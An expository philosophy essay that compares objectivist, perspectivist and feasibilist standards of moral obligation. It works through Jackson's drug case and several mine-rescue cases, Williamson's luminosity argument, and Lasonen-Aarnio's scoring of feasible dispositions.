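In 1932, H. A. Prichard argued that our duties depend on our state of mind. If they depended on facts we might not know, he thought, we might have duties but could never "do a duty … because it is a duty". W. D. Ross took the same side in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). Zimmerman notes in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* that Ross had earlier proposed an objective view of obligation in *The Right and the Good*.

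Prichard and Ross are usually said to hold that our obligations depend on what we actually believe. Most later perspectivists prefer a less subjective standard. Zimmerman (2006) compares three accounts of obligation, on which we ought to maximise actual value, maximise expected value, or do what we think will maximise actual value. He rejects the first and third and defends a refined version of the second, in which the agent's evidence determines the expected values. He admits that this account may give little help to people who are unsure of their obligations and want to know how to act.

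### Which information counts?

Perspectivists who all tell Jill to give drug A in Jackson's case can disagree when her beliefs differ from what her evidence supports. Suppose a leaflet on her desk names C as the cure, and such leaflets are right 999 times in 1,000. Jill carelessly misreads it and becomes certain that the cure is B. But the leaflet contains a misprint, and the cure is in fact B.

| What the standard depends on | The drug Jill ought to give |
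|---|---|
| Her actual beliefs | B |
| Her justified beliefs | A |
| The evidence available to her | C |
| What she knows | A |
| What she is in a position to know | C |
| All the facts | B |

Given Jill's justified beliefs and her knowledge, B and C are equally likely to be the cure, because she has not taken in the leaflet's actual contents. But her evidence makes it 99.9% likely that C is the cure. That gives C an expected value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, higher than drug A's 7.6.

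**Actual beliefs.** The strongest case for this view is a doctor who has overlooked the leaflet and thinks that B and C are equally likely to kill. As far as she could tell, she would be gambling with John's life if she gave C. Spelman argues that perspectivists who reject objectivism because it permits unreasonable risks should be just as worried about cases like this, and so should base obligations on what the agent believes.

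But this view makes it too easy to escape an obligation. Kiesewetter objects that people could avoid one by failing to believe an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, someone lets a baby eat a sweet from a packet marked "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" without making the connection. The view also implies that if Hitler believed commanding genocide was best, it was morally permissible for him to do so. Spelman accepts this implication, but says we can still judge that commanding genocide was far from the morally best thing to do. Most people would count the implication as a reason to reject the view.

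**Justified beliefs.** If the agent's beliefs must be justified, the fanatic and the careless reader fail the standard, but a diligent doctor with misleading evidence can still meet it. The requirement works less well for people who have formed no belief. If the person with the packet never wonders whether the sweet is safe, he may have no justified belief that it is poisonous, even though the warning is in front of him.

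**Available evidence.** Kiesewetter prefers this view. He takes a person's evidence to be the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly. This gives the right answer about the packet of sweets and about the careless reader of the leaflet. But if the leaflet is in a locked cupboard, or a colleague who knows the answer is a phone call away, it isn't clear whether the evidence is available to Jill. It may also be unclear to her what her evidence supports.

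**Knowledge.** Many philosophers think reasons for acting are facts. The fact that it is raining is a reason to take an umbrella, but you can't take one for that reason unless you know it is raining. Errol Lord counts every fact a person is in a position to know, so the overlooked leaflet matters on his view.

Knowledge is a demanding test, and *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, by Jonathan Way and Daniel Whiting, describes a case that poses a problem for it. A doctor can try to give a drug that would save her patient's life, which has a value of 1, or one that would only relieve the patient's suffering, which has a value of 0.8. Given what she knows, it is certain that she can give the weaker drug but only 70% likely that she can give the stronger one. The expected value of trying is therefore 0.8 for the weaker drug and 0.7 for the stronger one, so on a view based on knowledge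 she ought to try to give the weaker drug. Yet she reasonably, though falsely, believes that she can give the stronger one, and she seems callous if she doesn't even try to save the patient's life.

Available evidence seems to be the best of these standards for judging a decision after the event, since it holds careless people responsible for what they should have noticed without penalising careful people for what they couldn't have found out. But anyone who uses it has to specify how thoroughly the agent should have looked for evidence.

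### Must a standard be able to guide the agent?

Perspectivists often argue that a standard for action has to be able to guide the people it applies to, and that objectivist standards can't do this. Way and Whiting set out a common version of the argument, which is close to Lord's:

1. If you ought to do something, you are able to do it for the reasons that make it the case that you ought to.
2. If you are able to do it for those reasons, they fall within your perspective.
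3. So if you ought to do something, the reasons that make this the case fall within your perspective.

Way and Whiting object that "able" is ambiguous. A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve there and then. Likewise, you have the general ability to take an umbrella because it is raining, even when you don't know that it is. If the argument is about general abilities, its second premise is false. If it is about specific abilities, its first premise needs support, because an objectivist could accept that we need only the general ability.

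Lord supports the first premise with an argument about credit. He thinks that you are obligated to do something only if you can do it in a way that earns you credit, and that you earn credit only by acting for the right reasons. If a doctor gives a patient the right drug because she wants to free up space in her own pockets, she does what she ought to do but deserves no credit for it.

Way and Whiting describe another doctor in reply. She believes, on good evidence, that she can give her patient either a life-saving drug or a painkiller. But something she couldn't have known about prevents her from giving the life-saving drug. If we can be obliged to do only what we can do, she isn't obliged to give it. She ought to give the painkiller, since the only other option is to do nothing. But if she does, she deserves no credit, because as far as she knows she is choosing to let the patient die.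 So she ought to do something she can't do creditably.

A defender of Lord might say that she ought to *try* to give the first drug. Way and Whiting reply that we can imagine that she can't even try, just as a loving parent may be unable to try to kill her child. One could also say that she deserves some credit for relieving pain, but that would support only the weaker conclusion that some of the reasons behind an obligation must fall within the agent's perspective. The agent could then still be ignorant of the most important reasons.

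The example is contrived, but it shows a real problem for perspectivists. They want an agent's obligations to depend on her information, but she often can't tell from it what she is able to do. Graham classifies Zimmerman and Kiesewetter as ecumenists because, on their views, an obligation depends partly on which options the agent really has. Kiesewetter suggests that a perspectivist could avoid the problem by treating "ought to act" as "ought to intend".

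Way and Whiting's objection doesn't affect the argument from Jackson's case, which they deliberately set aside. Jill's difficulty is that knowing A is objectively wrong doesn't help her choose among the three drugs, not that she can't act for the right reasons.

Graham thinks objectivists can answer this version too. He compares morality with self-interest. Suppose a selfish person becomes convinced that only pleasure and pain make her life go well or badly. She can combine this theory with a theory of rational choice to decide what to do when she isn't sure which option will bring her the most pleasure. Whether her life goes well still depends on how much pleasure she gets, not on her evidence about it. In the same way, Jill can use an objectivist theory to work out how wrong it would be to give each drug in each possible situation, and then choose using expected values. Perspectivists might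 object that the decision theory, rather than the objectivist theory, is guiding her. Graham replies that nobody can apply a perspectivist theory without logic, so it seems arbitrary to forbid an objectivist to use decision theory.

He also doubts that anyone has explained what sort of guidance morality must provide, or to whom. A small child can't use any moral theory, and neither can an adult who always makes a logical mistake when applying a principle to a case. Philip Fox starts from a weaker demand, that a normative theory can at least sometimes guide action correctly, and argues that no theory could ever do so if objectivism were true. His argument, if it works, avoids the complaint that perspectivists expect morality to guide everyone in every situation, but it requires a stronger claim about objectivism.

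The argument from guidance therefore doesn't refute objectivism, but it does show that an objectivist who wants to advise Jill needs a second principle that takes her information into account. That principle picks drug A, and Jill will use it when she decides what to prescribe.

### Advice from people who know more

The argument from advice is the most serious challenge to perspectivism. Suppose a colleague knows that C is the cure and tells Jill, "You ought to give C." On the evidence she had before he spoke, she ought to give A, so he seems to have said something false or answered a question she wasn't asking.

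Objectivists can say simply that the colleague is right and Jill was wrong. But this works only if the adviser knows everything relevant. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, change the mine so that the adviser knows more than the rescuer but still doesn't know where the miners are. The adviser has evidence that the attempt to block shaft A would fail and flood both shafts partially, drowning one miner wherever they are. He also has evidence that leaving both shafts open would save everyone if the miners are in A and drown everyone if they are in B. These are the expected numbers of survivors:

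| Choice | On the rescuer's information | On the adviser's information |
|---|---|---|
| Try to block A | 5 | 9 |
| Block B | 5 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 5 |

The adviser should say, "You ought to try to block A." This seems like good advice, yet he knows it isn't objectively best, because blocking B would save all ten if they are in B, and doing nothing would save all ten if they are in A. *What's at Stake* uses the same kind of case against Graham. When we advise people, we tell them what looks best on our own evidence, which is usually better than theirs but still incomplete. The objectivist therefore cannot explain in general why advice sounds correct, and can say only that the adviser, too, is recommending a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a major one.

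Perspectivists still need to explain the better-informed colleague's advice. Kiesewetter's defence relies on the timing of judgements about what someone ought to do. On a view of this kind, what Jill ought to do when she writes the prescription depends on the evidence she will have by then. When a trustworthy colleague tells her that C is the cure, his advice changes her evidence and so helps make it true that she ought to give C.

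Timing also explains why Jill should look for more information. Before she asks anyone, her best option has an expected value of 7.6. If she could find out for certain which drug is the cure, she would give it and achieve a value of 10. The information can therefore raise the expected value by up to 10 − 7.6 = 2.4, and she ought to ask for it if the delay and trouble would lower the value by less than that. A perspectivist can say that by asking, she finds out what she ought to do when she prescribes.

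Now suppose the advice can't reach Jill because the colleague is on a train with no signal. He says to another passenger, "Jill ought to give him C." His remark can't change her evidence, so a perspectivist has to say that it is false, or that he means only that it would be best if she gave C. This reading isn't absurd, because if the passenger asked whether Jill would be making a mistake by giving A, the colleague might well say that she would be doing the only sensible thing. Still, his remark sounds true, and objectivists can explain why more simply.

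Kolodny and MacFarlane raise a related problem about advice from unexpected sources. After the rescuer says that he ought to leave both shafts open, a physicist arrives with proof that the miners are in shaft A. If he meant what he ought to do given only his own information, her advice doesn't correct him. If he meant what he ought to do given her information as well, his statement was false, even though he had reasoned well.

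Björnsson and Finlay think the second of these results is harmless. People deliberate about what they ought to do given the fullest information they will get before they have to decide, and the rescuer reasonably expected no more to arrive, so his mistake was not irresponsible. They acknowledge the odd result that the physicist makes his statement false by helping him, since it would have been true if she had stayed silent. The perspectivist reply based on timing has the same result, which seems tolerable because the rescuer wanted to save the miners more than he wanted his earlier statement to be true.

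### Does "ought" have several senses?

Objectivists and perspectivists could also both be right about different things. In *On What Matters*, Parfit distinguishes several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we believed what the evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and these beliefs were true. He later adds a moral-belief-relative sense, in which an act is wrong if the agent believes it is wrong.

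An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes someone who throws a baby's sweet into the dirt for his own amusement. The sweet is poisonous, so he unknowingly saves the baby's life. His act is wrong relative to his beliefs but right relative to the facts.

The essay argues that we can't manage with one sense of "wrong" by asking whether an act is wrong "given only" certain information, because no fact by itself settles what we ought to do. For example, whether you ought to save a drowning child depends on whether two more children are drowning behind you. This conclusion seems too pessimistic. When we ask what Jill ought to do given her evidence, we consider how likely the other possibilities are on that evidence, rather than imagining a world in which nothing else is true. Expected values already include those possibilities.

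Contextualists such as Björnsson and Finlay think that "ought" has one meaning but that context determines which information is relevant, much as it determines whom "we" refers to. Kolodny and MacFarlane instead defend relativism, the view that the rescuer and the physicist disagree about the same claim, whose truth depends on the information of the person assessing it. The claim that the rescuer ought to block neither shaft is then true relative to his information and false relative to hers.

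Relativism easily explains how the physicist can contradict the rescuer. This is harder for contextualists to explain, because on their view the two may be talking about different bodies of information. Björnsson and Finlay answer that people deliberate to promote what they value, such as saving lives, rather than to establish whether a particular sentence is true. When the physicist says "No", she may be rejecting the plan rather than the rescuer's exact claim. *Disagreeing about 'Ought'* (2014) accepts that this explains how advice connects with deliberation, but denies that it explains how we report disagreements about what people ought to do.

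Graham, Kiesewetter, and Way and Whiting all reply that a person deciding what to do asks a single question. Jill may believe that she ought to give A relative to her evidence and ought not to relative to the facts, but she can't rationally intend both to give it and not to give it. She needs a conclusion about what to do that isn't relative to either. *What's at Stake* doubts that her question has one fixed answer, because people with different evidence can each correctly answer it differently. It suggests instead that what ultimately matters to her is how John fares, which is objective, and that she should use her evidence to answer the question. The use of the word "wrong" seems to be the only part of this that either Graham or Zimmerman would need to deny.

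### When only one verdict is possible

Even with an account of what "ought" means, we still have to choose a standard. Suppose a hospital reviews Jill's conduct in the leaflet case. She gave John B because she misread the leaflet, and it cured him because the leaflet had a misprint. The review form has one box, for whether her decision was acceptable. She chose correctly relative to the facts but badly relative to her evidence, so the hospital has to decide which standard to apply before it can fill in the box.

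The answer depends on what the hospital will use the verdict for. If it is deciding whether to let Jill prescribe without supervision, it should judge her by the evidence she had. Leaflets of this kind are right 999 times in 1,000, so a doctor who always went against them would kill 999 of every 1,000 patients. If the hospital is deciding which drug to give the next patient with John's complaint, it should use the fact that B cured him, regardless of why Jill chose it.

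If the hospital judges Jill by her evidence, it also has to say by what time she needed to have that evidence and how much effort it expected her to put into finding it. It could ask whether she chose the option with the highest expected value, given what she knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, by the time she had to prescribe. By this standard, in Jackson's original case, without the leaflet, Jill did well to give drug A if nobody could have told her which drug was the cure, but if she could have found out with a two-minute phone call, she should have made it.

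## Test whether agents can track their own information

Even if the hospital judges Jill by her evidence, she may not know what that evidence supports or which option has the highest expected value. She may then be able to meet the hospital's standard only by luck, which was the original objection to "choose the best".

### Another Mining Disaster

Lasonen-Aarnio describes a rescuer who spends her evenings calculating the expected values of actions in imaginary mining accidents. Today she faces exactly the accident she analysed last night. She remembers that one of options A and B has an expected value of 10 and the other 0, but not which is which. She is certain that option C has an expected value of 9. If she stops to redo the calculation, all the miners will die.

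| Option | Expected value if A was the best | Expected value if B was the best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 9 |

The numbers are the same as in the first mine, but they are now expected values instead of lives saved. She should surely choose C. But she knows that C doesn't maximise expected value, so by choosing it she knowingly breaks the standard that most perspectivists recommend. If A is in fact the best and she picks it on a hunch, she meets the standard only by luck.

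A perspectivist could insist that she ought to choose A but that we shouldn't blame her for choosing C. Objectivists excused the rescuer who blocks neither shaft in the same way, so perspectivists who found that excuse too weak can't comfortably rely on it here.

Lasonen-Aarnio adapted the case from one Shelly Kagan published in 2018. Holly Smith discussed an earlier version in 1988 under the name "the Problem of Doubt". Spencer and Wells (2019) describe a fire with a similar structure.

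The problem can also arise from forgetting, not just from difficult arithmetic. Suppose the rescuer once worked out how strongly her evidence supported some claim, but now remembers only that it made the claim either very likely or very unlikely, but not which. Option A has an expected value of 10 if the claim is likely and 0 if it is unlikely, option B has the reverse, and option C has 9 either way. Again she should choose C, although she knows that it isn't the best option on her evidence.

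### Why expected expected value doesn't help

Since the rescuer is unsure of the expected values, perhaps she should maximise their expected value. If she thinks A and B are equally likely to be best, A gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, B also gets 5, and C gets 9. This seems to give the right answer, C.

The calculation uses the wrong probabilities. Perspectivists calculate expected values from a probability function, which assigns probabilities to claims according to the laws of probability. Those laws give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Given the probabilities and values of the possible results, it is a mathematical truth that A has an expected value of 10. So A's expected expected value is 1 × 10 = 10, B's is 0 and C's is 9, and A is still the best option.

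Lasonen-Aarnio points out that this is true even if the probability function assigns probability 1 to the facts about its own probabilities. The rescuer could know exactly how likely each result is and still have forgotten what those numbers add up to.

A perspectivist could stop requiring that the rescuer's confidence obey the laws of probability and use her actual, 50–50 confidence in the two figures, which would favour C here. But the rescuer could also forget the results of a calculation based on her actual confidence, and the same problem would then arise for the new standard.

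### Williamson's argument

The rescuer has a poor memory and no time to think. But Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that even someone who is paying full attention cannot always tell what she is experiencing, what she believes or what evidence she has.

He calls a condition luminous if, whenever we are in it, we are in a position to know that we are. We are in a position to know something if no obstacle blocks our way to knowing it, even if we haven't noticed it yet. So a distracted person who fails to notice a headache is not a counterexample to the claim that headaches are luminous.

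Suppose you wake up freezing at six in the morning. You warm up so gradually that you can't detect any change from one second to the next, and by noon you feel hot. All morning, you attend carefully to whether you feel cold, so you know whatever you are in a position to know about it. The argument starts by assuming that feeling cold is luminous:

1. At six o'clock, you feel cold.
2. Whenever you feel cold, you know that you feel cold. (This is the assumption of luminosity.)
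3. If you know at one second that you feel cold, you still feel cold at the next second. (This is the margin-for-error premise.)
4. By 1 and 2, you know at six o'clock that you feel cold. By 3, you therefore still feel cold one second later, and by 2, you know it then too.
5. Repeating the last step for each of the 21,600 seconds until noon, we conclude that you feel cold at noon.

But at noon you feel hot, so 2 or 3 must be false. Williamson rejects 2. If he is right, there is at least one second when you feel cold but aren't in a position to know that you do. Hughes (2018) sets out the repeated step in much the same way in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle 'Ought-Implies-Can'*.

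Our limited ability to tell similar feelings apart supports the margin-for-error premise. Suppose you last feel cold at 9:30:00. If you believe then that you feel cold, you will probably still believe it at 9:30:01, when it has become false. Williamson thinks you can't know something when you are this close to being wrong about it, so your true belief at 9:30:00 isn't knowledge.

The argument about being cold also applies to being in pain, believing something or having evidence for something, as long as we can move out of the condition gradually. A condition is transparent if we are always in a position to know whether we are in it, and Srinivasan (2015) concludes in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege* that no condition is transparent. We can still usually know whether we are cold, just as we usually know where we parked the car.

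### Is the margin for error real?

The main objection is that your belief may not outlast the feeling. Suppose that feeling cold partly consists in being disposed, when you attend to how you feel, to judge that you feel cold. Your belief and your feeling will then end together. You won't falsely believe at 9:30:01 that you feel cold, so no nearby mistake prevents you from knowing it at 9:30:00. Brian Weatherson, Selim Berker and others argue that conditions tied to our beliefs in this way would escape Williamson's argument. Srinivasan argues elsewhere that even these conditions wouldn't escape it.

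The objection has some force for simple sensations but less for emotions. Srinivasan reports that even after careful reflection, she is sometimes unsure whether she is angry or merely annoyed. She always knows that she feels *this* way, but not always whether "angry" is the right word. She also cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the philosophers Peter Carruthers and Eric Schwitzgebel, who argue from experiments that people make mistakes about their own minds even in favourable conditions.

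The objection is of little use to a perspectivist who judges people by their evidence. Jill misread the leaflet and was convinced that it named drug B, but it didn't. Believing that you have certain evidence doesn't guarantee that you have it, in the way that believing you feel cold might guarantee that you do.

Other critics, including Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, deny that knowledge has to be safe from nearby error. Berker and Wai-hung Wong suspect that the argument is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which we remove one grain of sand at a time and conclude that a single grain is still a heap. Hughes reports Williamson's reply that the argument works just as well for conditions with sharp boundaries. The margin-for-error premise is also about what you *know*. We can support it by considering how reliable your beliefs are, without assuming that one second can never make the difference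 between feeling cold and not.

### Experience, knowledge and evidence

Williamson's argument creates trouble for each of the main kinds of perspectivist standard.

**Experience.** Suppose you ought to believe there is a cat on the road if and only if you have an experience as of a cat. Fog gradually thickens until you can't see the cat. Near the point where the experience ends, you may be unable to tell whether you still have it. If you go on believing there is a cat, you may meet the standard by luck.

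**Knowledge.** It is even easier to be wrong about what we know, because a false belief can seem just like knowledge. Suppose blocking the wrong shaft would drown all ten miners and flood a town, killing 990 people. Blocking neither shaft would still save nine miners. A colleague whose reports are right 99 times in 100 tells the rescuer that he saw the miners in shaft A.

If he did see them, most of us would say she now knows where they are. On a common version of the knowledge standard, whatever she knows has a probability of 1, so blocking A has an expected value of 10 and she ought to do it. If he was mistaken, she knows only what he told her, which makes it 99% likely that they are in A. Blocking A then has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = 0, and she ought to block neither. She can't tell these situations apart. When he is mistaken, she might meet the standard only because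 she is too tired to lift the sandbags. Blocking A may also seem reckless in both situations, which would be a separate reason to reject this version of the standard.

People can be wrong about what their evidence is as well as about what it supports. Lasonen-Aarnio uses a story about Greek gods in an escape room to show how hard it would be to know exactly what your evidence is. You know that Dionysus and Ares are in the room, and for every other god, you know that he or she isn't. But you aren't sure that your list of gods is complete, so you don't know that Dionysus and Ares are the only ones there. This matters because the two alone would get drunk and fight, but with almost anyone else's help they could probably escape. Similarly, you could know of each fact whether it was part of your evidence and still not know that you had considered all your evidence.

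In Williamson's example of the cold morning, we might be wrong about whether we feel cold for only a second or two, when little is at stake. Forgotten calculations, misunderstood evidence and false beliefs that seem like knowledge matter much more in practice, and we don't need his argument to see that they happen.

### What perspectivists can say

One reply is that the standard applies only to ideal agents, who never forget and can calculate instantly. This is a reasonable way to describe perfect rationality, and an ideal agent in Another Mining Disaster would choose A. But the actual rescuer, for whom we wanted a standard, can make the same choice only by luck. Unlimited computing power also wouldn't guarantee that an agent knew what her evidence was.

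A perspectivist could say that the rescuer ought to choose A relative to her evidence, but ought to choose C relative to her uncertainty about what her evidence supports. Andrew Sepielli defends a similar view, on which different orders of rationality can conflict and we can't weigh them against each other. This explains why both answers seem partly right. But the rescuer can act on only one of them, and the view gives her no way to choose between them. The levels also have no obvious end. If she had worked out last night which option was the best hedge, and had forgotten that too, she would need another "ought" for her uncertainty about hedging.

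**Smith's ranked rules.** A more practical reply is to give people several rules and let them use the best one they can. Smith, in *Making Morality Work*, keeps an account of what makes acts right in a top tier and puts usable decision guides in a lower tier. Graham (2019), in *Making Morality Work*, a review with the same title as the book, calls the demand for guidance behind this approach the "Usability Demand". In earlier work, Smith suggested that what is subjectively right depends on the highest-ranked principle the agent is able to use. For the mine, a simple ranking might be:

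1. Choose the option with the best result.
2. Choose the option with the highest expected value.
3. If you can't tell which option that is, choose one you know to be nearly as good, and avoid any that might be far worse.

The forgetful rescuer can't use the first two rules, so she uses the third and correctly chooses C without needing luck.

The approach works less well when people are wrong about which rules they can use. Suppose the rescuer confidently misremembers B as the option with the expected value of 10. She thinks she can use the second rule, and it leads her to B, the worst option. If being able to use a rule requires getting the right answer from it, she can't use the second rule and ought to choose C, but she doesn't realise this and would choose C only by luck. If she only needs to get *some* answer from the rule, then the second rule applies to her and she ought to choose A,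 the option it really favours, but she would again do so only by luck. We could avoid both results by counting whatever she derives from the rule as right, but then we would have to approve any miscalculation, however careless.

Smith's ranking is therefore better at helping people who know they are uncertain than at removing luck from every case. She may be able to accept this limitation, since her aim is to make morality usable.

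Perspectivists can also deny that people need to know anything about their own mental states to meet a standard without luck. On this view, people need only respond to their experiences in the right way. For example, you can pull your hand away from a hot stove because it hurts, without first forming the belief that you are in pain.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that we can respond reliably to a condition only if we know we are in it. But it doesn't help the forgetful rescuer, because she has to get from her mental states to expected values, and no response available to her would reliably pick out A. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of the cat in the fog, because our responses can be as coarse as our beliefs. Perspectivists would have to show that we can respond to every difference between our experiences.

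They could instead ask that our confidence decrease as the experience fades. Small errors in responding would then lead only to small errors in confidence. This seems better than a standard with a sharp cut-off, but matching our confidence *exactly* to the experience would still sometimes take luck.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

The principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't rule out standards that require what we can't reliably do. In Another Mining Disaster, the rescuer can choose A just by picking it, even though she can't reliably pick whichever option has the higher expected value. To rule out the problem, a perspectivist needs a stronger principle, such as Lord's principle about credit.

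Hughes attacks a popular argument for the weaker principle, and his reasoning also makes the stronger one harder to defend. The argument is that moral obligations always give guidance, an obligation to do the impossible couldn't guide anyone, and so nobody has such an obligation. Hughes denies that obligations always give guidance. Suppose that Asha ought to give a patient morphine if he is in extreme pain, and that his pain slowly fades. If no condition of this kind is luminous, there can be a moment when he is in extreme pain but she isn't in a position to know it, so she has an obligation that can't guide her.

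Hughes argues that if Asha gave him the morphine because it is "better safe than sorry", her belief that she *might* have an obligation would be guiding her, rather than the obligation itself. Likewise, the rescuer who chooses C is hedging against the possible expected values, and the fact that A has the highest one plays no part in her choice.

A defender of guidance could make the weaker claim that an obligation must be able to guide people who know about it. Asha's case doesn't refute this claim, but the claim would show only that people can fulfil the obligations they know about. Hughes thinks that "ought" doesn't imply "can", though he allows that someone might find a better argument that it does.

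### Accepting luck

Srinivasan thinks we should accept that luck affects whether we do what we ought to do. She mainly argues against the view that anyone who knows a moral rule, and is competent to follow it, must be blameworthy if she breaks it. Suppose Fred knows that he ought to give to the more effective of two charities. He researches them thoroughly and gives to charity B because his evidence favours it, but A is more effective. He has broken the rule through bad luck and doesn't seem blameworthy.

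Fred's rule depends on facts outside his mind, but Srinivasan argues that a rule telling him to choose the charity his evidence favours would have the same problem. He could do his best and still be wrong about which charity that is. If no condition is transparent, an agent can blamelessly violate any rule. She compares this with the story of Oedipus, who kills his father and marries his mother without knowing who they are.

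This argument is about breaking rules by bad luck, which is different from being able to meet them only by good luck. Srinivasan notes that perfect access to the facts wouldn't prevent lucky successes. For example, Fred could pick the better charity without looking, even if he could easily find out which one it is.

Ignorance of what a standard requires doesn't by itself make every success a fluke. Srinivasan imagines a rule on which the holder of a lottery ticket ought to buy a Ferrari today if and only if the ticket will win tomorrow. Nobody can know today what the rule requires. But if there are a million tickets and one winner, 999,999 people will meet it by not buying a Ferrari, which is hardly a remarkable coincidence. She uses the example to argue that a rule can guide people who don't know what it requires. It also suggests that Williamson's argument isn't enough to show that people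 can sometimes meet a standard *only* by luck. Another Mining Disaster is a clearer case of needing luck, because the rescuer has no similarly safe way to maximise expected value.

Many externalists, who think that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts outside the believer's mind, still conclude that for any standard, there are situations in which we can meet it only by luck. They think the most we can say for people who fail is that they aren't to blame. That seems too little to say for the rescuer who chooses C. She deliberately does something other than try to maximise expected value, and chooses well, whereas Fred tries to maximise it with his charities and fails through bad luck. Srinivasan says she is unsure what to make of the similar cases that Regan, Jackson and Parfit describe.

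Perspectivists can make the weaker claim that agents need luck less often to meet perspectivist standards than objectivist ones. This is plausible for the first mine, where the rescuer knows the odds. Srinivasan replies that it may not be true in general. If Schwitzgebel is right that we often know the world around us better than our own minds, a standard based on outside facts could sometimes be easier to meet reliably. To compare the standards, we would have to study how people actually go wrong.

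Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that people don't have perfect access to their own perspectives, but rejects the bleak conclusion. In her view, a rescuer who picks A succeeds by luck because she has no feasible way of choosing that would reliably lead to the best option, and lack of access is only part of the reason she has none.

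## Apply a standard based on what is feasible

A feasibilist judges the rescuer by comparing how she chose with the other ways of choosing that were open to her. Lasonen-Aarnio describes the parts of this comparison in several papers, and we can put them together as a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as success and how much each possible result is worth.
2. Decide which features of the situation to hold fixed and which to vary, and give more weight to more normal cases.
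3. List the dispositions the agent could have exercised in that situation.
4. Score each disposition by the average value of its results over the relevant cases.
5. Compare the agent's disposition with the best one on the list.

Each step involves a choice, and the verdict can depend on how we make it.

### The foreman's tip

Suppose the foreman now tells the rescuer which shaft the miners are in. In normal cases of this kind, foremen are right 95% of the time. She has no time to check the tip, and a false tip would sound just like a true one.

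Let the value of a result be the number of miners saved. We hold fixed the flood, the ten miners in one shaft, the shortage of sandbags, the lack of time and the fact that the foreman has given a tip. We vary the miners' location and whether the tip is true, along with irrelevant details such as the colour of the sandbags. The score of a disposition D is then:

score(D) = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + wₙ × vₙ

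Each v is the value of D's outcome in one relevant case, and each w is the weight of that case. The weights add up to 1. In this example, we can group the cases into those in which the tip is true, with a total weight of 0.95, and those in which it is false, with a total weight of 0.05.

| Disposition | Saved if the tip is true | Saved if the tip is false | Score | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
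| Follow the tip | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Block neither shaft | 9 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Defy the tip by blocking the other shaft | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Follow true tips and defy false ones | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |

The last disposition would be perfect, but an agent who can't tell true tips from false ones couldn't have it. The best feasible disposition is therefore to follow the tip.

If the tip is right in a proportion r of the relevant cases, weighted by how normal they are, following it scores 10r. This is more than the 9 for blocking neither shaft only if r is above 90%. If foremen were right 85% of the time, following the tip would score 8.5, so the rescuer should block neither shaft. If they were right half the time, the tip would be worthless and the scores would be the same as in the first mine.

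These scores resemble expected values, but their weights depend on how normal each case is, not on how likely the rescuer thinks it is. If she assumed for no good reason that foremen are right only four times in five, the expected value of following the tip would be 8 by her estimate, but its score would still be 9.5. Lasonen-Aarnio points out in *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* that people can be wrong about how good a disposition is, or have no opinion about it.

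We also have to decide how close to the best is close enough. Blocking neither shaft scores only half a life less than following the tip, but over a hundred floods it would save 900 miners instead of 950. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, how large a shortfall is acceptable depends on context. Anyone using the standard should probably settle this before learning how many miners survived.

### What the results are worth

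Feasibilists can use a value function that gives no credit for near misses, as in a penalty shoot-out, or one that gives partial credit, as in darts, where a throw nearer the centre usually scores more. This choice can change what the rescuer should do in the mine. Suppose that saving all ten miners has a value of 1 and any other result has a value of 0. In the first mine, blocking neither shaft scores 0 and guessing scores ½. So feasibilism implies that the rescuer should block neither shaft only if we also judge that saving nine people is nearly as good as saving ten.

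The value function can also reflect what is at stake. Suppose that blocking the wrong shaft would drown ninety people in a nearby village as well as the ten miners. Following the foreman's tip would then score 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is worse than blocking neither. The rescuer should follow the tip only if it would be right more than 99% of the time.

The same method applies to beliefs. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than a true one is good, and that suspending judgement is neutral. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2, then believing that an unseen coin landed heads scores ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, and suspending judgement scores 0. Suspending judgement is therefore better, even though it can never result in a true belief. She prefers to count knowledge, rather than true belief, as success, which changes some verdicts. For example, a disposition to believe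 that your lottery ticket will lose, just because of the odds, scores very well if the aim is truth, but badly if the aim is knowledge and the odds alone can't give you knowledge.

One could object to using averages, because a rescuer who follows the tip will lose all ten miners in five floods out of every hundred, while one who blocks neither shaft will never lose more than one. Lasonen-Aarnio calls the weighted average a natural way to score dispositions, but not the only possible one. A more cautious evaluator could give extra weight to disasters. Looking only at the worst case would be hard to defend, however, because the rescuer would then have to ignore even a tip that was right 999 times in 1,000.

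### Competent failure and incompetent success

Now suppose the foreman says the miners are in shaft A, but they are in B. One rescuer follows the tip and blocks A, and all ten miners drown. Another goes against the tip, blocks B, and saves all ten.

The rescuer who followed the tip lost the miners and failed to choose the best option, but exercised a disposition that scores 9.5. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this a "competent failure". The rescuer who went against the tip had an "incompetent success", choosing the best option through a disposition that scores 0.5. According to a feasibilist, only the rescuer who followed the tip chose well.

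These cases show that exercising a good disposition is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. When the tip is false, the two are incompatible, because any rescuer who follows the best feasible disposition will lose all the miners, and a rescuer can save all ten only by choosing badly.

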